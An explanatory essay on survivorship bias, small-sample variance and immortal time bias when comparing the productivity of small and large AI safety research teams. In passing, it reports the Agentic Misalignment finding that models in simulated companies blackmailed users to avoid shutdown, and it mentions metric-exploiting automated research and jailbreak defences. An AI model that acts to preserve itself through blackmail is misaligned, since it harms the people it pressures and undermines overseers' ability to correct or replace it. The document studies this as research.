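# Survivorship bias in counting influential small-team AI safety results

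## The argument from famous small-team safety results

Several of the best-known results in AI safety have fewer than ten authors. One could argue from them that funders have little reason to pay for large teams, since a handful of people can produce a finding that the whole field uses. That conclusion may be true, but a list of famous findings cannot establish it, because the list omits the projects, small and large, that produced nothing.

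Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter while ignoring those that did not. The usual example is the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, who studied how to reduce bomber losses to enemy fire in the Second World War. Only the bombers that returned could be inspected. Holes in them showed where a bomber could be hit and still fly home, so Wald's analysis favoured armour for the areas where returning bombers were undamaged, because hits there were the most likely to bring a bomber down. For research projects, the filter is influence. Influential papers are easy to find, but two people who abandon a project after five months usually leave no record of it.

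Comparing teams without this error requires a few definitions. A hit is a research result that passes a stated threshold of influence, such as being in the most-cited tenth of safety papers of its year. A researcher-year is one person working full time on research for one year, so six people working half time for eight months amounts to two researcher-years. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the researcher-years worked, including those that produced nothing. The denominator is the full set of projects or researcher-years from which the hits came. "Small" and "large" describe the number of people who worked on a project, not the size of their organisation. In the examples below, a small project has at most eight listed authors, and a large one has fifteen or more listed contributors.

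### Results from small teams

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a failure that safety researchers had discussed mostly in theory, in which a trained system keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding it for what it does. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out which goal it had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it in all 114 trials, which fits "move right" better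 than "go to the wall". Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

The paper has six authors, at Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh and Google's laboratory DeepMind, though the official 2022 conference version lists five because one joined after the deadline for adding names. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on the subject, brought the team together. The camp and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) funded the work, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation also supported one author. Two established safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, gave guidance throughout, and Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralization". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term for a known problem and examines which training objectives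 avoid it. In theory, it concludes, training for the highest average score can allow the failure, while minimising the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable score does not.

A second example is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues looked for those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity while a penalty keeps most of its own units silent. Its units scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than the directions other methods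 found, although the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer. The reconstruction also lost information. Substituting it for the real activity in one layer of a small model raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Five people wrote that paper. They were affiliated with EleutherAI, an open research group; MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The cloud company CoreWeave donated computing, OpenAI donated model credits, and the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS supported individual authors. A leading machine-learning conference published a version with the same five names in a different order (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

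The most widely publicised of the three is *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them send emails and read sensitive information. They tested whether a model would act against its own company when it faced replacement or when the company's direction conflicted with its goal. In some scenarios models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. The report has eight authors, three of them MATS alumni, and was published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Willison, in a weblog post also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, remarked that the blackmail scenario had already drawn a lot of media attention when Anthropic described it in the document accompanying Claude 4. Some of the finding's fame therefore came from a large company's product launch. *Agentic Misalignment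 in Summer 2026*, a sequel by Lynch, Hughes and three colleagues (2026), describes four further kinds of failure. Its lead author did the work on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the others came from Anthropic, MATS and the UK AI Security Institute.

### Results with long author lists

Large teams have also produced famous results. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) has 51 authors, all at Anthropic. They trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels marking harmful answers. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using about ten written principles, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and the team used those judgements as the reward for reinforcement learning.

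In October 2023, within weeks of the five-author paper on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic published its own study of the same method, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which has 24 authors. The Anthropic team trained its autoencoders on 8 billion samples of a model's activity, at least 160 times as many as the smaller team used in a run, and credited the smaller team with investigating the approach independently. Later researchers use both papers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), for example, lists both in its references. The two papers are the closest thing in the record to a matched pair, since a small team and a large one had the same idea at about the same time, and the comparison favours neither size.

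*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) is a recent large-team paper on defences against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Its statement of contributions names fifteen people, from those who built the detectors to those who managed the project. Outside organisations, including the British and American government institutes for testing AI, attacked versions of the system to find its weaknesses. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the design of one kind of detector, is also the first-named author of the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, so the same researcher appears on both the small-team and large-team lists.

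### The argument and its premises

The Effective Altruism Forum post *ingredients for creating disruptive research teams* makes a claim close to this argument, that disruptive research teams seem to be fairly small. The claim describes teams that someone has already judged disruptive, but a funder needs to know how often small teams turn out to be disruptive. If most research teams are small, most disruptive teams may be small even when small teams hardly ever succeed.

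Applied to AI safety and reconstructed in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Certain safety results were influential.
2. Few people made each of them.
3. Therefore adding headcount is not what produces influential results.

There is decent evidence for the first premise. The name "goal misgeneralization" stuck, many researchers took up sparse autoencoders, and newspapers covered the blackmail scenarios. Whether each result counts as a hit still depends on the threshold, and one later paper or a burst of press coverage isn't enough to settle that. The larger problem is that the premise is true by construction. The results are on the list because they are famous, so their fame is no evidence about the projects that never became candidates.

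The second premise depends on whom one counts. The contribution statement in *Constitutional AI* names five people under "research", including Jared Kaplan, who developed the main ideas, and Yuntao Bai, who ran most of the experiments. Most of the others built or maintained infrastructure for the experiments, such as the pretrained models, the reinforcement-learning software and the computing cluster. Bricken and colleagues mark five of their paper's 24 authors as core contributors. If only these people are counted, each Anthropic paper is the work of five people, as is the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

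The small teams are bigger if we also count the people whose work they relied on. The five-author paper analysed openly available language models that another group of more than ten people had trained, and it scored its results with a method from a team at OpenAI. The problem it addressed came from the superposition hypothesis, which owed much to a sixteen-author Anthropic paper from 2022. None of these people appear in the author list, because academic custom credits them through citations. Inside a company, the people who build the equivalent tools often become co-authors. Part of the apparent difference in team size therefore comes from how universities and companies assign credit.

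Overlap among the researchers also weakens the argument, because it means the three small-team results are not independent trials of small teams. Lee Sharkey is an author of both the CoinRun paper and the five-author paper on sparse autoencoders, and Evan Hubinger advised the CoinRun team and co-wrote the blackmail report. The results may owe as much to a few well-connected researchers, and to the programmes that found and paid them, as to the number of people on each project.

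Different questions also need different amounts of equipment. A few people could retrain an agent on a simple video game. In 2022 they could hardly have run the reinforcement learning behind *Constitutional AI*, which used a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and software that dozens of colleagues had written. If small teams choose questions they have the equipment to study, their successes show that such questions can matter, but not how much the same people would have found by studying questions that need more equipment.

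### What the examples can and cannot support

People who cite these results may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that small teams can produce influential results. One example proves it, and survivorship bias does not weaken that proof, because failures elsewhere would not undo the success. The claim refutes the view that influential safety research now requires a large laboratory, and it gives funders a reason not to reject a proposal merely because only four people signed it.

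A stronger claim is that small teams produce more hits per researcher-year than large ones. Testing it requires the hit rate for both groups, but a list of successes gives only the hits, not the researcher-years. The rate for three hits is 0.1 per researcher-year if they took 30 researcher-years and 0.001 if they took 3,000, and the list of famous papers would look the same in both cases. The total for large teams should also include the years staff spent on dropped projects, even though companies have no obligation to disclose those projects.

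The most important claim for someone funding a new position is that the next hire should go to a small team. Even accurate hit rates for both small and large teams would not establish this, because a hit rate is an average over everyone already at work, and the decision depends on what one more person would add. A team of five with a superb record may have no use for a sixth member, and a team of forty may have a poor record because it lacks a single engineer. The problem remains if the new person starts a separate project, since good mentors may be scarcer than applicants and the most promising questions may already have people working on them.

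The average record of a field's groups can differ greatly from the effect of adding one more group. Suppose that several groups pursue independent routes to the same goal, and that every route takes exactly thirty years. The answer then arrives in year thirty whether there is one group or ten, so the tenth group adds nothing. Suppose instead that each group has a constant chance of succeeding in any given year, with an average wait of thirty years. With *n* groups, the expected wait for the first success is 30/*n* years. A second group cuts it from thirty years to fifteen, while an eleventh cuts it from three years to about two years and nine months, even though all the groups are equally productive and their average record stays the same. Finding out which case a real field resembles would require comparing similar teams that did and did not gain a member, or similar periods with more and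 fewer teams at work.

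## How a list of successes distorts the comparison between small and large teams

Suppose someone lists every influential AI safety result of the past five years and finds that small teams produced most of them. Small teams may have succeeded more often, but they may also have attempted most of the projects, or their failures may have left fewer traces. Some teams that are large today may also have been small when they succeeded. The worked examples below use invented figures to consider these possibilities one at a time. In them, a small team has at most eight people and a large team has at least fifteen.

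### Unequal amounts of work

A group's hits equal its hit rate multiplied by the researcher-years it worked. Write r_s and r_l for the hit rates of small and large teams, and Y_s and Y_l for their researcher-years. On average, then,

small-team share of the list = r_s Y_s / (r_s Y_s + r_l Y_l)

Suppose small teams worked 300 researcher-years and large teams 100, and both produced 0.02 influential results per researcher-year. A list of those results would contain six from small teams and two from large ones, so small teams would account for 75% of the list even though both groups were equally productive. If large teams had instead produced 0.04 per researcher-year, they would have four results on the list, and small teams would still account for 60% of it despite being half as productive. Large teams would need three times the small-team rate to fill half the list.

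If we know the total researcher-years for both groups, we can correct for this by dividing the ratio of hits by the ratio of years. This gives the rate ratio, which is the small-team hit rate divided by the large-team hit rate. In the first case it is 3 divided by 3, or 1.

Totals for AI safety are hard to find. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations doing technical safety research and estimates each one's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time workers as one. The estimates are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Of the 66 listed organisations that were active in 2025, 51 had ten FTEs or fewer, but together they accounted for only 245 of the 604 FTEs, about 41%.

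Measuring success per organisation and per person can lead to opposite conclusions. If a list of hits were split evenly between organisations above and below ten FTEs, the smaller ones would look less than a third as productive per organisation, but nearly one and a half times as productive per person. Even the per-person rate compares organisations rather than project teams.

The staff figures may also be too low. Readers questioned the analysis's low counts for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30), and its author replied that the method could miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time. Such an undercount would make the hit rate for large organisations too high.

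### Failures that leave no trace

Someone who sees only the projects that left a record will find the hits but undercount the researcher-years spent. If a share m of a group's researcher-years leaves no record, and all its hits remain visible, the estimated hit rate is r / (1 − m), where r is the true rate. With m at 0.6, only 120 of the 300 small-team researcher-years in the example are visible, so six hits give an estimated rate of 0.05 per researcher-year instead of 0.02.

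The comparison between small and large teams is distorted only if m differs between the groups. The estimated rate ratio is the true one multiplied by (1 − m_l) / (1 − m_s), where m_s and m_l are the missing shares for small and large teams. If both groups lose the same share, each hit rate is too high, but the ratio between them is right. Suppose instead that m is 0.6 for small teams and 0.2 for large ones. The large teams' two hits now fall in 80 visible years, a rate of 0.025, and small teams appear twice as productive when the two are equal. If the missing shares are swapped, small teams appear half as productive.

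In AI safety, the distortion could plausibly favor either small or large teams. For small teams, *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on a survey of 123 alumni of the MATS fellowship, and warns that the survey was voluntary and skewed heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. For large teams, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee told the magazine that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to attempt. Determining which group loses more of its failures would require records of projects listed when they started.

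The formula leaves out another effect of company secrecy. An unpublished result can hardly become one of the most-cited papers of its year, so a restrictive publication policy removes potential hits as well as failures. If a company withholds a share h of the results that would have become hits, the estimate is r(1 − h) / (1 − m), where r is the rate if the company published everything. When h and m are equal, the two effects cancel. When h is larger, the estimate understates the researchers' ability, although it fairly describes their influence outside the company.

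People who study success professionally often leave out failures too. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn from one another, once asked some "best practices" experts whether they had looked at failures as well as successes. They said they had not, because they were interested in success (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). But a habit shared by every successful firm may be just as common among bankrupt ones.

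Lists based on fame can also miss successes. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) screened over 37,000 firms for sustained superior performance, measured by return on assets, and flagged ten as the strongest. It then checked nine well-known books on corporate success, which together used 209 of the firms in its data as case studies. Only one of the ten, the drug company Merck, appeared in any of the books. The books may have used a different definition of success, so the mismatch does not prove them wrong. But it suggests that a list of famous safety results could leave out undramatic work that many researchers use. This is a reason to define hits by a fixed threshold and count every result that passes.

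### Extreme results from small numbers

Even with complete records, small teams would tend to top any ranking by hit rate when they are no better than large teams, because the averages of small groups vary more. The mathematician Abraham de Moivre described this relationship in 1730. If single observations have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent observations has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so quadrupling the size of a group halves the spread of its average.

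*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people overlooked that small samples vary more than large ones. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, but so are the counties with the highest rates, so country living doesn't by itself explain the low rates. Both groups of counties have small populations. A county of 100 people has one of the lowest rates if nobody dies of the cancer and one of the highest if one person does.

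In a more expensive case, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began supporting small schools across the United States in the late 1990s, and other funders joined it. One argument for this was that small schools were overrepresented among high performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined the fifth-grade reading scores of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size had no bearing on scores, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools. Across all the schools, size had no apparent relation to fifth-grade scores. In eleventh grade, students at bigger schools did better, perhaps because a bigger high school can offer more subjects and more specialised teachers. In 2005 the foundation announced that it was moving away from converting large high schools into smaller ones.

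Bill Gates wrote in 2009 that many of the small schools the foundation had invested in had not improved achievement significantly. A commentary in Education Week (2010) replied that he had failed to appreciate what some of them had done. It said that students in three networks consistently outperformed teenagers with comparable backgrounds in conventional high schools, and that every graduate of one network, High Tech High, had been admitted to college. De Moivre's equation does not rule this out, since some small schools may be excellent. But when the best three networks are chosen after the results are known, luck could explain much of their lead. A better test is whether the same schools keep their lead in later years. Wainer notes that small hospitals often win praise for outstanding results and then slip back towards the average.

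The same arithmetic applies to research teams. Suppose that researchers average 0.03 hits per year, whatever the size of their team, and that hits occur independently. A team's chance of at least one hit is then 1 − e^(−0.03*Y*), where *Y* is its total number of researcher-years. The table compares a team of two with a team of forty, each working for two years.

| Invented example, 0.03 hits per researcher-year | Team of two | Team of forty |
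|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 4 | 80 |
| Expected number of hits | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 11% | 91% |
| Apparent hit rate after exactly one hit | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Standard deviation of the apparent hit rate | 0.087 | 0.019 |

A pair that gets a hit has an apparent rate of 0.25 hits per researcher-year, more than eight times its true rate. The team of forty would need 20 hits in two years to match it. If twenty separate pairs replaced the team of forty, they would also work 80 researcher-years, and the expected total would still be 2.4 hits. About two of the pairs would have a hit and rank at the top, while the other eighteen or so would rank at the bottom with none. Someone who sees only the top of the ranking will conclude that pairs are very productive.

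Missing failures also distort the comparison more when results vary widely. Suppose half of all small projects produce nothing and the other half produce something worth 20 units, while every large project of the same cost produces something worth 10. Both kinds average 10. If the failed projects go unrecorded, the remaining small projects average 20, while the large ones still average 10. A risky way of working can therefore look better than a safe one when it is no better on average.

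### When one hit repays many failures

A funder could accept all of this and still prefer to fund pairs. Counting hits gives a result that barely passes the threshold the same weight as one that opens a whole line of research. A funder's return per researcher-year is the hit rate multiplied by the average value of a hit, so if influence is very unequal, a group with a low hit rate can still have a high return. Suppose small teams produce 0.01 hits per researcher-year, worth 100 units each, and large teams produce 0.04, worth 20 each. Small teams have a quarter of the hit rate but yield 1 unit per researcher-year, compared with 0.8 for large teams.

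The best reply to anyone who dismisses small teams because most of them fail is that a few large successes can make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, argued in 2016 that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the total impact, and said it was open to funding work that was over 90% likely to fail. It would see a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It cited historical examples including the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

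The reply makes a low hit rate tolerable, but it does not show that small teams' hits are worth more. Large teams can also have rare and enormous successes. The funder still needs to know roughly how low the rate is. If the chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is 5% rather than 10%, the risky grant is worth half as much as the safe one. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy conceded that its examples might suffer from survivorship bias and that the number of failures behind each success was an open question, though it added that it had not picked them from a huge range of possibilities. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 for carrying it out.

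Estimates made in advance are a poor substitute for such a count. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the same funder's current policy statement, says that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose the safer option. Experience corrects this error slowly because, as the foundation Good Ventures observes, a strategy is harder to learn from when failure is common than when it is rare. Ten independent grants that each have a 10% chance of success will all fail 35% of the time. If the true chance is 5%, all ten will fail 60% of the time. A funder whose ten grants all failed can't tell from that record alone whether it was unlucky or overestimated their chance of success by a factor of two.

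When hits vary widely in influence, their average value is even harder to estimate than the hit rate. If one result in fifty accounts for most of a group's influence, a sample of five hits will probably omit it and make the group look worse than it is. A sample that does include it will make the group look much better than it is.

### Teams that grow after a success

Successful teams often attract money and hire people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a safety research organisation's announcement, describes plans for a new technical governance research team and for programmes supporting more than 20 fellows a year. If someone later sorts teams by their present size, the work that growing teams did while they were small is counted as large-team work.

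Medical researchers call a similar mistake immortal time bias. Immortal time is a period in a study when a participant cannot have the outcome being studied, such as death, because of how the researchers defined the groups. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain it with a hypothetical study of whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens life. The study compares winners with similar scientists who never won, and follows everyone from the day they published their discoveries. Because prizes come years later, a winner must have lived until the award to be in the winners' group, while a scientist in the comparison group could have died the week after publication. The winners therefore have a period of guaranteed survival that the prize did not cause.

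Real studies have made this mistake. One found that Academy Award-winning actors lived almost four years longer than less successful ones, but *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* reports that a reanalysis allowing for the problem found no significant difference. In research on corticosteroid drugs, patients joined the treated group by filling a prescription after leaving hospital, so they could not have died or returned to hospital before filling it. According to Catalog of Bias' *Immortal time bias*, the original studies put the rate of bad outcomes among treated patients at 0.66 times the rate among the untreated. Moving the waiting time to the untreated group changed the figure to 0.79, which removed more than a third of the apparent benefit. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* shows that the bias grows in proportion to the misplaced time.

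Suppose that fifty research teams of four people each work for two and a half years, for a total of 500 researcher-years. Ten of the teams produce one influential result each, so the rate is 0.02 per researcher-year. Those ten raise money, grow to twenty people each, and work for another two and a half years, producing ten more influential results in another 500 researcher-years. The other forty teams disband. The rate was the same for small and large teams. But anyone who sorts the teams by their latest size will credit the large ones with 20 results in 600 researcher-years, or 0.033 per researcher-year, and the small ones with no results in 400 researcher-years.

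This error counts against small teams, whereas the list of famous small-team papers favors them. As in the medical cases, the way the groups were drawn up fixed the outcome in advance, but here it guaranteed the event instead of ruling it out. A team that grew because of a hit must have had that hit during the misplaced years, whereas a future Nobel laureate cannot die during them.

The bias can change direction if teams grow for other reasons. Suppose funders enlarge ten teams because their plans look promising, before any of them has a hit, and all ten early hits come from the forty teams that stay small. Sorting by latest size now gives small teams ten hits in 400 researcher-years and large teams ten in 600, so the rate ratio is 1.5 when it should be 1. *Implications of immortal person-time when outcomes are nonfatal* gives the general version of this result for medicine, which is that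 the bias depends on how the event rate in the misplaced time compares with the rates in the two groups.

The AI safety field's own staff estimates have this problem. When a reader objected that the 2015 figure in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was too high, its author explained that the model assigns each organisation its current staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. An earlier version of the estimate assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size.

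The choice of assumption matters a great deal for young organisations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, launched in 2023 with eight people. The analysis lists it at 19 FTEs, which makes 57 researcher-years for 2023 to 2025 if its headcount was constant, but steady growth from one person to 19 would make about 30. By 2026, a job advertisement from Apollo put the team at about 35. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* calls a technical organisation small if it has fewer than 10 FTEs and growing if it has 10 to 30, so Apollo outgrew both categories in about three years. Apollo is one of the author affiliations on the five-author paper on sparse autoencoders, so classing that paper by Apollo's current headcount would move it from the small side of the comparison to the large side.

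The person-time approach from epidemiology can also correct the comparison between small and large teams. In a study of prizewinners, for example, a laureate's years before the first prize count as years without a prize, and only the later years count as years with one. For research, each researcher-year and each hit would be counted under the team's size class at the time. This requires dated staff records, or at least a headcount for each project while it was running.

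Dated records would not remove the differences between teams that grew and teams that did not. Yang and colleagues make the same point about laureates, who had to live long enough to win and may have been healthier to begin with. A team that reaches twenty people may have had a better leader or a better question from the start, and these may contribute more to its later hits than its size does. A lucky first hit can also bring money, applicants and readers, all of which make another hit more likely. Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that when past success makes future success more likely, the highest performers are not the ones with the highest expected skill.

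## How to calculate hits per researcher-year

Replacing the invented figures above with real ones requires deciding which results count as hits and whose time counts as research. Each decision can change the estimated rate by a factor of two or more, and several favour one size of team. In the examples below, a small team again has at most eight people and a large team at least fifteen.

### Choosing the threshold

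The simplest definition of a hit is a fixed number of citations, say 100. Anyone can check it, but it favours older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. Ranking each paper against others from the same year removes most of that advantage. *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's analysis of safety publications worldwide, treats the most-cited 10% of each year's articles as top-cited. A paper from January still has eleven more months to collect citations than one from December, which matters for the first year or two.

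A percentile threshold also fixes the share of papers that are hits in advance. If a tenth of all papers are hits, the field produces a tenth as many hits as papers per researcher-year, whether the papers are good or bad. A team can then raise its own rate by splitting one study into three papers. Counting at most one hit per project prevents this.

The hit rate also depends on which papers are ranked. ETO used a very broad definition of AI safety and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, so the top tenth contains about 4,500, or 750 a year. Dividing 750 by roughly 600 full-time researchers would give more than one hit per person per year. That rate is absurdly high because the articles come from far more people than the staff estimate covers. If the denominator comes from a staff list, the numerator should therefore include only hits by people on that list. Even in a narrower set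 of papers, work at the edge of the field, such as research on image classifiers that resist tampering, can take most of the top places because it has many readers outside safety.

Citations measure how much researchers discuss a result, but a funder may care more about whether anyone uses it. One could define a hit as a method that at least one AI company applies when training or testing a model it releases. This definition favours practical methods over theory and demonstrations of problems. The CoinRun experiment, for example, showed that an agent could learn the wrong goal, but it gave companies little they could apply to their own models. The definition also favours teams inside companies, which can pass a method directly to colleagues. *Constitutional AI* counts as a hit because Anthropic uses the method to train its own models. A fairer rule would count adoption only by organisations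 that employed none of the paper's authors, though companies don't always disclose which methods they use.

Expert rating avoids some of these problems. Researchers read reports with the names and affiliations removed and score how much each one contributes. They can judge work that has no citations, such as a paper that appeared last month or an unpublished report of a negative result. But if three people each spend two hours on each of 200 reports, the rating takes 1,200 hours, about two-thirds of one person's working year. Blinding also fails for the results that matter most here, since almost any safety researcher would recognise the blackmail study. And a reader can often guess from the amount of computing in an experiment that a large company ran it.

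These definitions will give different results, so the analyst has to choose one before seeing which teams pass. Otherwise, the analyst can pick whichever supports a preferred conclusion. Suppose small and large teams each worked 300 researcher-years. Small teams have six papers in the top 5% and large teams have three. Each group has nine in the top 10%, and in the top 20% small teams have 15 and large teams have 21. Small teams are therefore twice as productive as large ones at the 5% threshold, equally productive at 10%, and about 30% less productive at 20%.

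Trying several definitions in good faith causes a milder version of the same problem. If four independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, the chance that at least one will is 19%. Real measures overlap, so the figure is lower in practice, but still above 5%. The remedy is to write down the set of papers, the threshold, the date for counting citations and the size cut-offs before anyone matches papers to teams. The analyst can still report other thresholds afterwards as checks on the main result.

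### Whose time to count

Suppose four fellows on a twelve-week programme begin a project, and two of them continue for another six months until they have a paper. The table adds up the time that all four spent on the project.

| Invented project | Full-time weeks |
|---|---|
| Four fellows during the programme, 12 weeks each | 48 |
| Two of them afterwards, 26 weeks each | 52 |
| Mentor, one-tenth of full time for 38 weeks | 3.8 |
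| Research manager, one-tenth of full time for 12 weeks | 1.2 |
| Engineer on loan from the mentor's employer | 3 |
| Two fellows' unpaid preparation, quarter time for 12 weeks | 6 |
| Four fellows' unpaid revisions, two weeks each | 8 |
| Total | 122 |

The project took 2.3 researcher-years, at 52 weeks to the year. Counting only the fellows' weeks on the programme would give 0.9 and overstate the hit rate by a factor of two and a half. Most of the uncounted time comes after the programme ends, when its organisers may no longer be keeping records.

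The mentor adds only 3% of the total, although the project might have failed without one. A researcher-year measures time, not skill or scarcity, so an hour from a leading scientist counts the same as an hour from a beginner. A funder who wants to allow for this can also calculate hits per dollar, since salaries at least partly reflect the difference.

A consistent rule is to count everyone who worked on the project itself, including engineers and research managers, and to leave out people who made tools that the project only used. Counting authors would be less consistent, because a company may list its infrastructure staff as authors, while a small team that uses free public tools only cites the people who made them. Under this rule, an engineer who adapts training software for one experiment counts, but the people who trained the underlying language model don't, even if they work at the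 same company. If a support team serves ten projects, each project's total includes a share of the team's time.

Unpaid work costs a funder nothing, but it is still research time that someone could have spent on another question. Leaving it out of the researcher-year count probably favours small independent teams, which may rely more on students and volunteers. But employees of large companies also work unpaid evenings, so a survey of unpaid hours should ask both groups.

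The time that successful researchers spent on earlier failures is the hardest to reconstruct. Suppose a researcher works for fifteen months on two projects that fail, then for three months on a third that becomes a hit. Counting only the third project gives a rate of 4 hits per researcher-year, while counting all eighteen months gives 0.67. The first figure leaves out the failed projects, even though they may have taught the researcher which question to ask. Even the second is far too high as an estimate for researchers in general, because the calculation started with someone who had succeeded.

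Following a cohort solves both problems. The analyst lists everyone working on a chosen date and counts all their research time and hits from then on. Each month still counts toward the size class of the team the researcher was in at the time. If our researcher spent the fifteen months in a team of twenty and the last three in a team of two, large teams get 1.25 researcher-years with no hit, and small teams get 0.25 researcher-years with one hit. This split gives the correct two rates, but the two-person team may have benefited from training that the large team provided.

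### Dividing the credit for one paper

The five-author paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues counts as five hits under full counting, which gives each author one credit, and as one hit under fractional counting, which gives each author a fifth of a credit. Similarly, the paper's four affiliations receive either one credit each or a quarter each. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) defines both methods but stresses that researchers have devised many others, and that many studies never justify the one they use.

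Full counting is a reasonable way to measure how many people or programmes took part in a hit. It makes poor totals because it counts shared hits more than once. Critics cited in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) make this objection to country statistics, where the publications of all countries add up to more than the worldwide total.

Full counting causes a more serious problem when calculating a rate per researcher-year. The sparse autoencoder paper has five authors and *Constitutional AI* has 51. Suppose each author worked on their paper for exactly one year. Full counting gives the small team five credits for five researcher-years and the large team 51 credits for 51. Both rates are 1, as they would be for a team of any size, so the method removes the difference that the comparison is meant to measure. Fractional counting gives each team one hit in total,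 so the rates are 0.2 and about 0.02 hits per researcher-year.

*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) argues that fractional counting is preferable to full counting for many purposes. The usual complaint about fractional counting is that equal shares misrepresent what each author did, but the paper notes that full counting also treats all authors alike. It also argues that full counting gives collaborative papers an unfair advantage, since every co-author gets credit for the whole paper and, in many fields, collaborative papers are better cited.

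Unequal contributions don't affect a comparison between size classes, because the whole paper belongs to one class however its authors divide the credit. They matter when a paper's authors belong to different groups being compared. If the four fellows in the table above published with their mentor, equal shares would give the mentor's employer 20% of the credit for the paper, while shares based on time would give it about 3%. A statement of contributions, if the paper has one, can help to choose between such figures.

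### When AI does part of the research

A researcher-year in 2026 is a different input from one in 2022, because AI agents now run some of the experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

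Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents then worked a total of 800 hours over five days and recovered 97%. They used about $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two researchers' week comes to 0.04 researcher-years. The agents' 800 hours equal twenty 40-hour weeks, or 0.38 researcher-years. If the agents' time is not counted, their better result appears to have taken almost no labour beyond building and running the agents. If an agent-hour counts the same as a human hour, the denominator includes labour that a funder can buy in any quantity for $22 an hour. The paper's five authors are a small team by any cut-off, but the agents worked more hours than a full-time researcher would in four months.

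Using AI agents for research is becoming more routine. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents work in parallel on one known fault in a model for up to 48 hours, or up to 240 agent-hours per fault. They read a shared survey of earlier methods, propose a new one, train the model, and post the result on a leaderboard. People still do much of the work that is hard to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an early stage of automation in which humans choose the research directions and judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment or only exploits the metric. Agent-hours therefore replace some human hours but also create new work for people.

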